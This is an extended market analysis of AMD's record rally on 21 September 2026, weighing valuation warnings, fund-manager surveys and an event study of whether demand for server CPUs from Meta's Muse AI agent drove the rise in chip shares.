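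Small investors do respond to attention when the company is large. *From Memes to Markets* (De Giorgi, Hirt and Schüttler, 2026) estimated how much attention on the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets added to the number of Robinhood customers who owned a given stock. The effect was strongest for obscure small companies and for highly visible large ones, a group that includes AMD. *The Buffett Effect* (2026) also found more retail trading in large companies after celebrated investors disclosed buying the shares. Both results make it more likely that the September headlines brought in new owners, but they don't show whether those owners could move the price of a $1 trillion company.

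Volatility is a better reason for concern than size. Gu and colleagues found that a cheerful mood on Stocktwits predicted significantly worse returns over the next month for volatile shares than for stable ones, but the difference between small and large companies was not statistically significant. AMD is very large but also very volatile, having risen about 25% in five sessions, so the research doesn't clearly predict its returns. The Robinhood data also end in 2020, before single-stock leveraged funds reached the US market. Those funds could make a large company's shares more sensitive to small investors than before.

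If AMD had fallen by 4.7%, the average loss in the Robinhood study, its price would have dropped about $29, from $615.52 to near $587. That is still well above its price of roughly $560 on the Friday before the rally. More than a third of the shares in the study did not fall at all. The effect also faded within 20 trading days, which for AMD would have been by 19 October, so it could not explain the sharp fall on 5 November.

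## The warnings of exuberance and the replies to them

On the day AMD set its record, the German market report *AMD-Aktie schießt auf neues Allzeithoch, doch das mahnt jetzt zur Vorsicht!* (2026) advised caution. It described the record as a breakout on the price chart, which traders usually welcome, but recalled how sharply chip shares had fallen over the summer. In the next two weeks, other commentators raised doubts about AMD, Intel and the wider market.

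Few of those who warned about the rally used the word "exuberance." Some thought AMD's share price was too high relative to its profits, some worried that the shares had risen too fast, and others worried that too few companies' shares were rising. Bulls answered each concern differently, and not equally well.

### What counts as exuberance

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made the phrase "irrational exuberance" famous in a December 1996 speech. The economist Robert Shiller used it as the title of a 2000 book, in which he described a feedback loop. Rising prices make investors enthusiastic, and the enthusiasm spreads from person to person along with stories that seem to justify the rise. More people then buy, some despite doubts about the price, because they envy those who have already made money or enjoy the gamble. Their purchases push prices up again.

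By this definition, a rally is exuberant only if the price is high and people are buying because it has gone up. AMD had already gained about 14% in the four sessions before 21 September, so some of Monday's buyers may have been chasing that rise. But they also had news of a popular product that runs on CPUs. Sound rallies and exuberant ones can both come with a good story, so the Muse story doesn't show which kind this was.

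Greenspan's speech also shows that a warning can come years before a crash. US share prices roughly doubled over the next three years before the crash of 2000 began.

### AMD's price and its profits

The price-to-earnings ratio is the share price divided by a year's profit per share. At a ratio of 40, investors pay $40 for each dollar of yearly profit. The trailing ratio uses the past year's profit, while the forward ratio uses the profit analysts expect.

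*AMD's Valuation Is Really Starting To Ruffle Feathers on Wall Street* (Sirois, 2026) put AMD's trailing ratio at about 161 and its forward ratio at about 40 on 7 October, when the shares had climbed further to $649.42. Dividing the price by each ratio gives a past profit of about $4 a share and an expected profit of about $16, so buyers were counting on profits to quadruple. Part of that increase may come from accounting, since analysts' forecasts usually leave out some costs that reported profits include, but most of it has to come from selling many more chips.

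Critics had complained about this for some time. *AMD-Aktie* (2026), a German report, judged on 5 August that AMD's share price no longer reflected the company's fundamentals and that the valuation looked excessive. The shares rose to a record in September, so anyone who sold on that advice got a lower price.

Drury made a more specific argument that month in *1 Major Red Flag AMD Investors Can't Afford to Ignore*, written for the investment site The Motley Fool. He wrote that Nvidia and AMD are in similar businesses, but that Nvidia's share price was already reasonable, while AMD's would look reasonable only if it stayed unchanged through about a year and a half of growth. He expected investors to move back into Nvidia eventually. Drury owned Nvidia shares, so he stood to gain if they did, though The Motley Fool owned and recommended AMD.

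By 21 September, AMD's forward price-to-earnings ratio was two and a half times Nvidia's. If AMD's share price stayed the same, its expected profit would have to grow 50% a year for a little over two years to bring the ratio down to Nvidia's.

A higher price-to-earnings ratio can be fair if a company is growing faster. The bulls in Sirois's account pointed to AMD's PEG ratio, which divides the price-to-earnings ratio by expected annual profit growth in percent. AMD's was 0.626, and investors often regard anything below 1 as cheap. With a forward price-to-earnings ratio of 40, that implies expected growth of about 64% a year. If growth turned out to be 30%, the PEG ratio would be 1.3. The bulls therefore can't use the PEG ratio to rebut doubts about the growth forecast, because the ratio is calculated from that forecast.

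The bulls' better argument is that profit forecasts for AMD had risen faster than its share price. Over the 90 days to 7 October, analysts raised their average estimate of its 2027 profit from $13.18 to $15.58 a share, or 18%. The share price on 21 September was only about 11% higher than in mid-June, when AMD's market value first passed $900 billion. The periods don't match exactly, but on these figures AMD's shares were slightly cheaper relative to forecast profit at their September record than in June. AMD's forward ratio was also no higher than usual for the company.

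### AMD's price and its sales

Profits can vary widely from year to year, so investors also use the price-to-sales ratio, which divides a company's market value by its yearly sales. AMD's revenue in the second quarter was $11.54 billion. Four quarters at that pace would bring in about $46 billion, and a market value of $1 trillion is about 22 times that amount.

If AMD's sales stopped growing, it would have to keep about 54 cents of every dollar of sales as profit for its current price to equal 40 times its yearly profit. But it expected a gross margin of about 56% in the third quarter, so making the chips would use up about 44 cents of each dollar. After production and the required profit, only about two cents would remain for research, marketing, administration and taxes. AMD's current sales could not support its price at that ratio, however well the company managed its costs.

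AMD's sales were growing quickly, however. Revenue rose 50% from a year earlier, and data center revenue rose 107% and made up 58% of the total. These figures imply that data centers accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the increase, and that revenue from everything else AMD sells grew only about 9%. Gaming revenue fell 31%.

AMD's management expected data center revenue to more than double in 2027. The table compares a market value of $1 trillion with several levels of sales. The last row doubles the second-quarter pace of data center sales and leaves the rest of the business unchanged.

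| Yearly sales | Price-to-sales ratio | Profit needed per dollar of sales, at 40 times earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $46 billion (second-quarter pace) | 22 | 54 cents |
| $52 billion (AMD's third-quarter forecast, times four) | 19 | 48 cents |
| $73 billion (data center sales doubled) | 14 | 34 cents |

At $73 billion in sales, AMD's stock price is no longer absurd. A gross margin of 56% would leave the company about $41 billion after manufacturing costs. It would need about $25 billion of that as profit to justify the price, leaving $16 billion for all other expenses. Sales would probably be higher still if management was right that data center sales would keep rising during the rest of 2026.

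Most of that growth was supposed to come from GPUs. According to Sirois, OpenAI had committed to AMD GPUs that draw 6 gigawatts of power, Meta to as much as 6 gigawatts and Anthropic to as much as 2. AMD planned to sell many of them in Helios, a complete rack of AI chips that had not yet shipped in large numbers. Helios was due to bring in its first revenue at the end of the third quarter. Management said that demand exceeded its first forecasts, but that manufacturing yields (the share of chips or systems that work) would take several quarters to improve.

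An investor who bought AMD because Muse would need CPUs was also making a large bet on Helios, a GPU product. If Helios ran late, AMD's shares could fall even if Muse needed as many CPUs as the optimists expected. Sirois also reported that AMD's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had fallen about 10% in the quarter while capital spending nearly tripled. This is normal for a company preparing a large product, but AMD will earn less from that spending if the product disappoints.

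### What would justify a $91 billion gain

To defend the day's rise, the bulls had to justify only the $91 billion it added to AMD's value, not the company's whole value. The shares rose slightly further after the close, to about $621.50 according to *AMD-Aktie mit +10%* (2026). The extra profit needed to justify the $91 billion depends on the price-to-earnings ratio that investors apply to AMD. The table also shows the extra sales AMD would need if it kept 30 cents of each additional dollar of sales as profit, an illustrative assumption.

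| Price-to-earnings ratio | Extra profit per year | Extra sales per year |
|---|---|---|
| 41 (AMD's that day) | $2.2 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 25 | $3.6 billion | $12.1 billion |
| 16.3 (Nvidia's) | $5.6 billion | $18.6 billion |

AMD would need sales about 16% above its second-quarter pace at its own ratio, or about 40% above that pace at Nvidia's. Either increase is possible for a company whose sales had just grown by half in a year.

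If Meta bought a large batch of processors once and AMD earned $3 billion on it, AMD would be worth roughly $3 billion more. To be worth $91 billion more, AMD would have to earn that kind of profit year after year, because Muse kept growing or because rivals' agents created the same demand. Intel, which competes with AMD for the same orders, also gained about $70 billion that day, partly on the same hope. Nobody could compare these sums with Muse's real needs because, as Implicator objected, nobody had measured those needs.

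The argument about Intel was similar but had less to do with GPUs. Moadel (2026), in *Intel Rises 3% as Chip Contender Caps Off Surprisingly Strong September*, described a debate on 30 September over whether Intel's share price already reflected much of its expected recovery. In Intel's favor, its leaders reported high demand for CPUs to run AI agents, and it had signed multiyear server agreements. Supply was still short of demand in important parts of the business, which supports prices but limits how quickly Intel can turn new orders into sales. Intel also still had to attract outside customers to its factories and get its newest manufacturing processes working well.

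### Shares that had risen very fast

Some warnings ignore the business altogether and look only at the price chart. The relative strength index (RSI) compares recent gains with recent losses, usually over 14 trading days:

RSI = 100 × average gain ÷ (average gain + average loss)

A share's RSI is 100 if the share only rises and 50 if its gains and losses are equal. A share is usually considered overbought when its RSI is above 70, which means its gains have been more than twice as large as its losses.

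AMD's RSI was probably above 70 on 21 September. The stock had gained about $123 in five sessions, so for the simplest version of the RSI to be 70 or less, its daily losses over the 14-day period would have had to total at least $53. Losses that large in the other nine sessions seem unlikely, though the sell-off of 14 September would have contributed some.

AMD's history shows that an overbought reading is a poor guide to timing. After the reading of 86 in October 2025, when the shares traded at about $241, the price fell to near $200 by the start of the following April. It then rose almost 76% within the month to a record of $353. FX Leaders' *AMD Stock Hits New ATH After Massive Breakout Rally* noted at that point that the RSI was nearing overbought territory again and that another momentum gauge was weakening. By 21 September the price was 74% above that record. A trader who sold on the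 October signal and planned to buy back a few months later would have benefited, but an investor who sold on the April one would have missed most of the year's gain.

Another common measure compares the price with its average over the past 200 trading days. In early June, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was 69% above that average, further than at any time in 25 years, according to the hosts of the investing podcast *The Compound and Friends*. The index would have had to fall 41% to reach the average if the average had not moved.

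Phillips (2026), in *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears*, reported the debate that followed on the program. Josh Brown, one of the hosts, compared chip companies with Cisco, which made networking equipment for the internet boom. Cisco was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000 but lost most of its value within two years. Denise Chisholm, a strategist at the fund company Fidelity, replied that the rise in Nvidia's and Micron's share prices matched their earnings growth. Based on past patterns, she estimated a 70% chance that chip shares would beat the market over the next 12 months.

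Less than three weeks later, the chip index peaked, and it then fell about 29%. That doesn't refute Chisholm's forecast, which ran to June 2027 and allowed a 30% chance of being wrong. A more serious problem is that she can't have had many close precedents from which to calculate those odds if the index really was further above its average than it had been for 25 years.

Phillips's earnings argument also fits AMD less well than the companies she named. She contrasted Cisco's price of more than 150 times earnings in 2000 with forward price-to-earnings ratios of 11 to 26 for the leading chip companies. AMD's forward ratio is about 40, and its trailing ratio of 161 is about the same as Cisco's at the peak. AMD's defenders can argue that its profits are about to catch up, but Cisco's shareholders also expected fast growth.

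### A rise that few companies shared

Market breadth is how widely shares take part in a rise. The S&P 500 can rise even when breadth is poor, because it gives larger companies more weight. If one company worth $900 billion gains 10% and another worth $100 billion loses 10%, an index of the two weighted by market value rises 8%, while an equal-weight index, which counts each company the same, doesn't move.

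By this measure the market was in poor shape, even on the day of the Nasdaq's record. MarketWatch's *The stock market is anything but normal right now* (2026) gave a fuller account on 2 October:

- The equal-weight S&P 500 was about 6% below its record, and a fund that tracks it was heading for its seventh losing week in a row.
- About 80% of the companies in the S&P 500 traded below their average price of the past 50 days, and about 60% below that of the past 200 days.
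- On the New York Stock Exchange, new lows had outnumbered new highs for 23 sessions running, the longest such stretch since October 2023.
- Technology was the only S&P 500 sector to rise in September.

Scott Brown, founder of the research firm Brown Technical Insights, told MarketWatch that technology stocks were hiding an obvious correction in the rest of the market. Jonathan Krinsky, a chart strategist at the brokerage BTIG, expected the gap between the S&P 500 and its equal-weight version to narrow. He thought this was more likely to happen because the big companies' shares fell than because the others caught up.

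In *Caution ahead, the market has bad breadth* (2026), Larry Berman, a commentator for a Canadian business channel, called poor breadth a leading indicator with imperfect timing. He did not advise selling everything, and he thought the market should hold up as long as the earnings outlook stayed strong. If companies outside the AI boom failed to confirm their forecasts when they reported third-quarter results, he expected the market to fall at least 10%, probably in 2027.

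The breadth warnings are weaker evidence about AMD than about the market. MarketWatch explained that bond yields had climbed over the summer and that higher borrowing costs tend to hurt small companies more than large ones. Shares in a small manufacturer with a lot of debt could fall for that reason even if every chip company was sensibly priced. If yields fell, the weaker shares could rise without AMD dropping. But poor breadth leaves the indexes dependent on a few AI companies, so a disappointment at one of them would do more damage.

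Jim Cramer, host of the American television program *Mad Money*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. On 28 September he told viewers that market breadth was the narrowest since the dot-com bust, and that they should concentrate their money in energy companies and CPU makers. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cramer's concentrated bet* (2026), he saw Muse as the start of a cycle of CPU demand for Intel, AMD and Arm that higher interest rates could not stop. He called Intel's fall of about $7 that day another chance to buy after a very steep rise.

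Cramer had a reasonable answer to the worry about interest rates, since Meta can pay for servers whether or not small companies can afford to borrow. His answer on valuation was weaker. Calling a fall a chance to buy assumes the shares were worth their earlier price, and for CPU makers this depended heavily on demand from Muse, which had not been measured. Concentration also increases the loss from a mistake. Arm, one of the companies he favored, lost 8.5% on the day of the broadcast.

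### How often large run-ups end in a crash

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You used the returns of US industries from 1926 to 2014 to test whether big rises in a whole industry tend to end badly. Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate, had argued that nobody can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. The three economists looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled over two years and had also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more at any point in the next two years.

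They found 40 such run-ups, 21 of which ended in a crash. Larger run-ups were more likely to crash. The chance was about 20% when an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years, and about 80% when it had beaten the market by 150 points.

Even so, the average return after a run-up was not unusually low, so Fama was partly right. Some industries kept rising, and those that crashed often gained for several more months first. An investor who sold at the first sign of a run-up would have avoided the crashes but missed enough gains to end up no better off on average. Chisholm could therefore be right that chip shares would probably beat the market over the next year, even though the risk of a crash was much higher than usual.

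Chip shares had roughly doubled in the year to June 2026 alone, far ahead of the market, so they were at least close to the study's threshold for a run-up. The fall of about 29% that followed was too small to meet its definition of a crash. The study's results apply to industries, and a single company's shares usually swing more. A 40% fall from AMD's close on 21 September would have taken its share price to about $369, still above the record set in April.

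Greenwood, Shleifer and You also found that some features of a run-up made a crash more likely, including high volatility and the issue of new shares. AMD's shares were volatile, and late in September the company agreed to pay about $8.2 billion in new shares for World Labs, an AI company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. According to Moadel, investors worried about dilution, in which each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. At AMD's market value of around $1 trillion, the dilution is less than 1%, which is too little on its own to be much of a warning.

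### Professional investors had the same doubts and kept buying

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month about their holdings and fears, and the answers help show whether small investors were unusual in their enthusiasm. The bank asks managers to name the most crowded trade, meaning a position that so many investors already hold that few buyers are left and many could sell at once. It also asks them to name the biggest tail risk, an unlikely event that would do great damage.

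卜's *高处不胜寒？* reported that a record 80% of fund managers in the June survey named chip shares as the most crowded trade. When asked what stage AI shares had reached, 56% chose "boom" and 21% chose "euphoria", the stage of extreme valuations. 卜's *美银基金经理调查* reported much less agreement about crowding in the September survey, which closed on 10 September, two days after Meta launched Muse. 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026) covered the October survey, the first after the rally, and EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) covered the November survey. A dash marks a figure that these accounts do not give.

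| Survey in 2026 | Chip shares the most crowded trade | AI bubble the biggest tail risk | Net overweight in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 80% | 28% | 26% |
| September | 53% | 28% | 30% |
| October | First, no percentage | – | 37% |
| November | – | 34% | – |

The last column is the percentage of managers who held more technology shares than their benchmark, minus the percentage who held fewer. After the rally, this difference reached its highest level since August 2020. In the same October survey, 45% of managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not.

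Some of the managers who bought more technology shares may therefore have expected a bubble, which would fit Shiller's description of people who buy despite their doubts. The optimists may also have done all the buying. Either way, professionals managing a combined $453 billion had moved further into technology, like the small investors posting about AMD.

They had a practical reason to do so. In September, 79% of managers thought that the largest cloud companies would not announce cuts to their AI spending in 2026, and chip companies' sales depend on that spending. But a net 33% also said that companies were investing too much, matching the record high, and 42% named AI spending by the largest cloud companies as the most likely source of a systemic credit crisis. Many managers seem to have thought the spending was excessive but likely to continue for at least a few more months. That is a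 good reason to own AMD for a while, but it doesn't justify paying a price that depends on its profits in 2030.

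## How much of the day's rise came from Muse

Those arguing over whether buyers paid too much for Muse's processor demand assume that Muse drove the buying. Reports published on 21 September disagreed about that, and some explained the rally without mentioning Muse. If Muse accounted for only a small part of the $161 billion that AMD and Intel gained, bad news about Muse's processor needs would threaten only that part.

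### The explanations published that day

Venema credited Muse with the gains in all three shares. The Straits Times gave Muse a smaller role, linking it to the rise in Meta's own shares, which came after the bank Wells Fargo raised its price target for the company. The newspaper linked the general rise in technology shares to signs that AI spending was still growing, and to falling oil prices and bond yields. Brent crude dipped below $100 a barrel on hopes of a breakthrough in Middle East talks at a United Nations meeting that week.

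StockStory's *AMD, Intel, and Qualcomm Shares Skyrocket, What You Need To Know* (2026), published at 1:05 p.m. New York time, did not mention Muse. It attributed the rise to cheaper oil, lower yields and good progress in talks between the United States and China before a summit planned for 28 September. Better relations would reduce the risk of new export controls on chips. Völkl's *Intel, AMD und Co* (2026) did not mention Muse either and emphasized the UN meeting, oil and interest rates.

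Investors also had company news to consider. Intel was reportedly near a deal with SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had forecast that Nvidia would double its chip shipments in 2027. 中国证券报's *美股半导体巨头，历史新高，盘中市值突破万亿美元* (2026) mentioned a rumor that Intel would work with the Taiwanese display maker AUO on chip packaging.

*Chip-Beben an der Börse* (2026), a German report, attributed the day's rise to an AI boom, an acquisition and a price increase. Neither The Straits Times nor StockStory mentioned an acquisition or a price increase at a chip company, so there is little support for either as a main cause.

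Lower yields can't explain much of a 10% rise. They help share prices because investors discount future profits less when interest rates are lower. A dollar due in ten years is worth about 61 cents today at 5% interest and about 68 cents at 4%. Even if all of AMD's profits lay ten years away, yields would have to fall by about one percentage point to make its shares worth 10% more. On 21 September the ten-year US government yield slipped back below 5%, and it had already been at 4.949% four days earlier.

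News about oil, interest rates and diplomacy should also help most companies, yet only 1.4 shares in the S&P 500 rose for every one that fell. But bitcoin gained more than 6%, which suggests that investors were more willing to take risks that day. When that happens, volatile shares such as AMD's usually rise more than the market, even if nothing has changed at the company.

### Separating the sector from the company

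Economists use an event study to separate a share's own news from the movement of its sector. They take several months of daily returns from before the event and estimate how strongly the share usually moves with the sector. A share that typically rises 1.5% when the sector rises 1% has a sensitivity, or beta, of 1.5. Subtracting the expected move leaves the abnormal return:

Abnormal return = share's return − (sensitivity × sector's return)

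The full method also subtracts the share's average daily drift, which is too small to matter on a day like this one.

Five other days in 2026 when the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index moved by about 3% or more give a rough idea of the sensitivities. The figures for 11 June come from 中国经营报's *美国三大股指全线收涨，费城半导体指数涨7.91%* (2026). Those for 17 September come from 东方财富网's *美股三大指数集体收涨 AI硬件股、芯片半导体股大涨* (2026), except Arm's, which is from 界面新闻's *美股收盘* (2026). The other three rows come from bulletins that the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 published during trading: *美股芯片股多数走低 Arm跌近10% 费城半导体指数跌3%* (2026), *费城半导体指数涨3%，ARM涨超4%* (2026) and *美股AI硬件板块集体走高 费城半导体指数涨3%* (2026). A dash marks a figure missing from the reports.

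| Date in 2026 | Chip index | AMD | Intel | Arm | Qualcomm | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June, close | +7.9% | +8.0% | +9.3% | +11.3% | – | +2.2% |
| 17 September, close | +3.1% | Over 6% | Over 7% | Over 8% | Over 2% | Over 2% |
| 28 September, morning | −3.0% | −5.1% | −6.1% | −9.8% | −7.2% | +1.7% |
| 2 October, morning | +3.0% | Over 3% | Over 3% | Over 4% | +2.3% | +2.8% |
| 27 October, morning | +3.0% | +5.4% | +3.5% | – | – | +1.2% |

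On these five days, AMD moved roughly one to two times as much as the index, and Intel's range was similar. Arm moved between 1.3 and 3.3 times as much. Five days are far too few for a proper estimate, and the falls on 28 September may partly have reversed gains that Muse had caused, but 1.5 and 2 are reasonable sensitivities to try for AMD and Intel.

On 21 September the index closed up 4.3%. At a sensitivity of 1.5 to the index, AMD would have been expected to rise 6.45%, so the index's rise doesn't explain 3.5 points of AMD's 9.95% gain.

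However, the index includes AMD, Intel and Arm, so their gains make the sector's rise look larger and the remainders smaller. If each made up 5% of the index, together they would have contributed about 2 of the 4.3 percentage points, and the other companies would have risen by about 2.8% on average. The last two rows of the next table therefore repeat the calculation with a sector gain of 3%.

| Sector's rise | Sensitivity | AMD's remainder | Intel's remainder | Arm's remainder |
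|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 1 | 5.7% | 7.8% | 12.9% |
| 4.3% | 1.5 | 3.5% | 5.7% | 10.7% |
| 4.3% | 2 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| 3% | 1.5 | 5.5% | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| 3% | 2 | 4.0% | 6.1% | 11.2% |

AMD, the company in the headlines, has the smallest remainder in every row. Its remainder was worth about $12 billion to $51 billion, and Intel's about $20 billion to $45 billion. So between a fifth and three-fifths of the two companies' combined gain exceeded what the sector's rise would predict. AMD passed $1 trillion so narrowly that it would not have reached that mark without its remainder.

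If Muse caused all of the remaining $12 billion to $51 billion of AMD's gain, it would need to bring in about $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion in extra profit a year, at 41 times earnings. That is far less than the whole $91 billion gain would require.

An event study also compares the remainder with the share's usual unexplained moves, to judge whether it could be chance. StockStory counted 65 days in the past year when Intel moved by more than 5%, about a quarter of trading days. An unexplained gain of 3.5% is probably not rare for Intel, even though many of those moves must have come from the sector. Arm's remainder is more striking, but it shrinks to about 4.3% at a sensitivity of 3, which Arm's fall on 28 September would support.

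### What else the remainder could contain

The remainder includes everything that affected a company differently from its sector. For Intel, that means the SK Hynix and AUO stories as well as Muse, and the calculation can't separate their effects. If hopes for Muse lifted other chip companies too, subtracting the sector's rise also removes part of Muse's effect.

The best evidence that Muse contributed to the rise is that all three CPU companies beat the sector on 21 September. They did not all do so on 6 May, when AMD's strong forecast set off a rally. The Standard's *AMD shares hit record high spark global chips rally* reported gains during trading of 18.9% for AMD, 9.8% for Arm and 2.6% for Intel, while Cyprus Mail reported a 3.3% rise in the chip index. At a sensitivity of 1.5, subtracting the sector's effect leaves about 14% for AMD and a negative figure for Intel. But on 21 September,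 Intel gained more than AMD. That fits a cause the CPU companies shared, such as Muse, which was expected to need many server CPUs.

Meta's 11.4% gain also supports the Muse explanation. Meta doesn't sell chips, so neither Huang's forecast nor a deal at Intel would explain its gain, and Wells Fargo raised its price target for Meta after Muse launched. Some investors who became more optimistic about Meta that day may have bought its likely suppliers for the same reason.

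The order of the gains is weaker evidence. Arm rose most on 21 September, followed by Intel and then AMD, but they finished in the same order on 11 June, almost three months before Meta launched Muse. Arm may have led only because its shares usually move sharply.

Nvidia's small gain in early trading on 21 September is only weak evidence that Muse drove the rally, because Nvidia also lagged the index on all four of the rising days in the first table. 中国证券报 reported gains of more than 9% for AMD and 10% for Intel at the time. The gap looks like a preference for CPUs over GPUs, which would fit Muse. If Huang's forecast had driven the rally, Nvidia should have been among the biggest winners.

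Qualcomm's rise is harder to attribute to Muse. The company is best known for phone chips and had much less to gain than AMD or Intel from new Meta servers, yet StockStory reported its shares up 7.4% by early afternoon. On 17 September and 2 October, they had risen less than the index. With a sensitivity of 1.5 and a sector gain of 3% to 4.3%, Qualcomm's remainder would be about 1% to 3%, compared with 3.5% for AMD. Qualcomm sells many chips to Chinese phone makers, so the trade talks are a plausible cause. Unless investors also expected Qualcomm to benefit from AI agents, something other than Muse could have produced a remainder nearly as large as AMD's.

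Muse probably added to the gains, most clearly to Arm's. The case is weaker for AMD, because a sensitivity of 2 explains most of its gain and Qualcomm rose almost as much without an obvious link to Muse.

### Thirteen days after the launch

An event study works best when everyone learns the news at a known moment, as with an earnings report. Muse had been out for 13 days before the rally, and Meta had no reason to hide that the agent ran on virtual machines. If the launch alone had made AMD worth tens of billions of dollars more, investors could have bought the shares the week Muse came out.

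Investors may have been waiting to see whether people would use Muse. An agent with few users needs few servers, so reaching the top of Apple's free-download chart was new information even though the product wasn't new. News of this kind also arrives gradually, and if some investors acted on it before 21 September, the one-day calculation would miss part of the effect. On 17 September, AMD, Intel and Arm had each risen about twice as much as the index or more. However, StockStory credited Intel's gain that day to lower yields and oil prices after the previous session's sell-off, which had followed the Federal Reserve's rate increase.

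Other events in those 13 days make a slow response to Muse hard to measure. After the calls for a slowdown in AI development, the chip index was down 6% early on 14 September, at 11,114.65 (每日经济新闻, *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点*, 2026), which implies a close of about 11,820 the previous Friday. A week later, on the day of the rally, the index was up 3% at mid-morning (每日经济新闻, *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至3%，报12279.52点*, 2026), which implies a close of about 11,920 on Friday 18 September. The index had therefore already recovered from the sell-off, so Monday's rise was more than a rebound.

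In the first hour or so of trading, AMD was already up 9.62% and had added about $88 billion in value, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体爆发，英特尔涨近9%，又一巨头市值破1万亿美元* (2026). It gained almost nothing more by the close, while the chip index's gain grew from about 2.3% to 4.3%. Most of AMD's buyers must therefore have acted on news from the weekend or early that morning. Muse's popularity fits that timing, but so do the trade talks and the fall in oil prices, which was already well under way.

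On Sunday 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse from shopping in its online store, which should have counted against the agent. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It had first asked Meta to keep Muse off the site, and Meta had refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

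Bishop's story appeared more than seven hours before US trading opened, yet Meta's shares rose from the start of the day. Investors may have missed the news or decided that Muse had enough other uses. The block did not directly reduce the number of virtual machines Meta had to run, but people have less reason to keep using an agent that can't shop at Amazon. Amazon also planned to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The restriction was therefore a problem for investors who expected rival agents to add to CPU demand, as well as for those betting on Muse.

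## Why Muse was expected to need more server processors, and what had not been measured

The argument for buying shares in CPU makers because of Muse starts from the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot uses processors for the few seconds it takes to write an answer, while an agent with its own virtual machine can keep working for weeks, and much of that work runs on CPUs. Investors therefore had good reason to expect a popular agent to need more CPUs than a popular chatbot, but on 21 September nobody outside Meta could have worked out how many more.

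### One request to a chatbot and to Muse

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether $300 is a good price for a pair of headphones. A CPU in the data center receives the message, splits it into tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and sends them to a GPU. The GPU computes the answer one token at a time until the model produces an end marker, and the CPU sends the text back. The software company Red Hat compares the CPU's role to a receptionist's. Both processors then handle other people's requests. The user has to ask again to learn tomorrow's price.

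The same person could instead tell Muse to watch the price for a month and order the headphones if they fall below $250. Meta has not published a record of such a task, but its descriptions of Muse suggest roughly these steps:

| Step | GPU work | CPU work |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The model decides what to check and how often | The virtual machine sends the model the request and saves the plan |
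| Setting up | The model writes a short script | The virtual machine stores the script and schedules it |
| Each price check | None, unless the page has changed and the script fails | A browser loads the page and the script reads the price |
| The price falls | The model writes a message to the user | The virtual machine sends it and waits for approval |
| Ordering | The model reads each checkout page and picks the next action | The browser fills in the forms and a security program checks what goes out |

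According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can open a browser, fill out forms and pay, and it asks the user before making a purchase. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Sheasha, an engineer and vice president at Meta, described each user's virtual machine as a Linux computer that can compile code, run scheduled jobs and handle several sub-agents at once. Sheasha also explained that data leaves this machine when the model has to reason. The GPUs are therefore elsewhere, and the virtual machine waits for their output.

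Meta describes each user's virtual machine as having its own browser, but XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) explains that the program that loads web pages runs in another virtualized environment, which the user's machine reaches through an intermediary service. A single Muse user may therefore occupy part of two CPU servers as well as part of a GPU.

Muse keeps checking prices after the user closes the app because the script, the schedule and the user's files are all on the virtual machine in Meta's data center. An agent running on a laptop would stop when the laptop went to sleep. 虎嗅网's *云端Agent兴起或将催生Agentic CPU新品类* (2026) gives this as one reason other AI companies were also moving their agents to the cloud. OpenAI, for example, began giving each user of its ChatGPT Work product a cloud workspace in July.

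A task that lasts a month doesn't necessarily need much processor time. If Muse checks the price every hour for 30 days, it makes 720 checks. If each check keeps one vCPU (a virtual processor assigned to a virtual machine) busy for 20 seconds, the month's checks take four hours of processor time. The vCPU is idle for more than 99% of the month, so Meta can use the hardware behind it for other people.

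Other tasks, such as compiling a large program or running a dozen sub-agents, are much heavier and could keep a machine busy for hours. *传媒行业海外AI瓶颈之二* (2026), a research note from the Chinese broker Huafu Securities, listed three ways Muse would add to CPU use: browsers and coding tools need computing power, parallel tasks raise peak use, and background work lasts longer. The note also noted that a faster model does little to shorten the wait when a tool is the slowest step.

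Agents also need more GPU work. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the virtual machine has to send it the growing record of the task each time. Analysts at the bank Citi later assumed about eight calls for a typical agent task, according to 龙's *Meta Muse对GPU和CPU意味着什么？*. Muse could therefore increase Meta's need for CPUs without changing the ratio of CPUs to GPUs much.

### The commercial evidence

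The bulls also had evidence from Intel, whose chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said it could supply only half the CPU demand it saw from frontier-model companies, the developers of the most capable AI models. 虎嗅网 reported a slightly different statement, that Intel could supply only half of its customers. If those were its largest customers, Intel could turn away the other half and still meet most of the demand.

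In either version, CPUs were scarce, which was good for sellers. *The Great Rebalance*, by the market research firm TrendForce, reported that both Intel and AMD were raising prices. The bulls could reasonably argue that they did not need an exact figure for Muse, since any extra demand would push prices up further.

Until Intel could make more chips, new demand would bring it higher prices but few extra sales. Buyers who can't get enough chips sometimes place the same order with two suppliers, which makes unmet demand look larger than it is. Tan was describing AI developers in general, so his figure did not show how much demand came from Muse.

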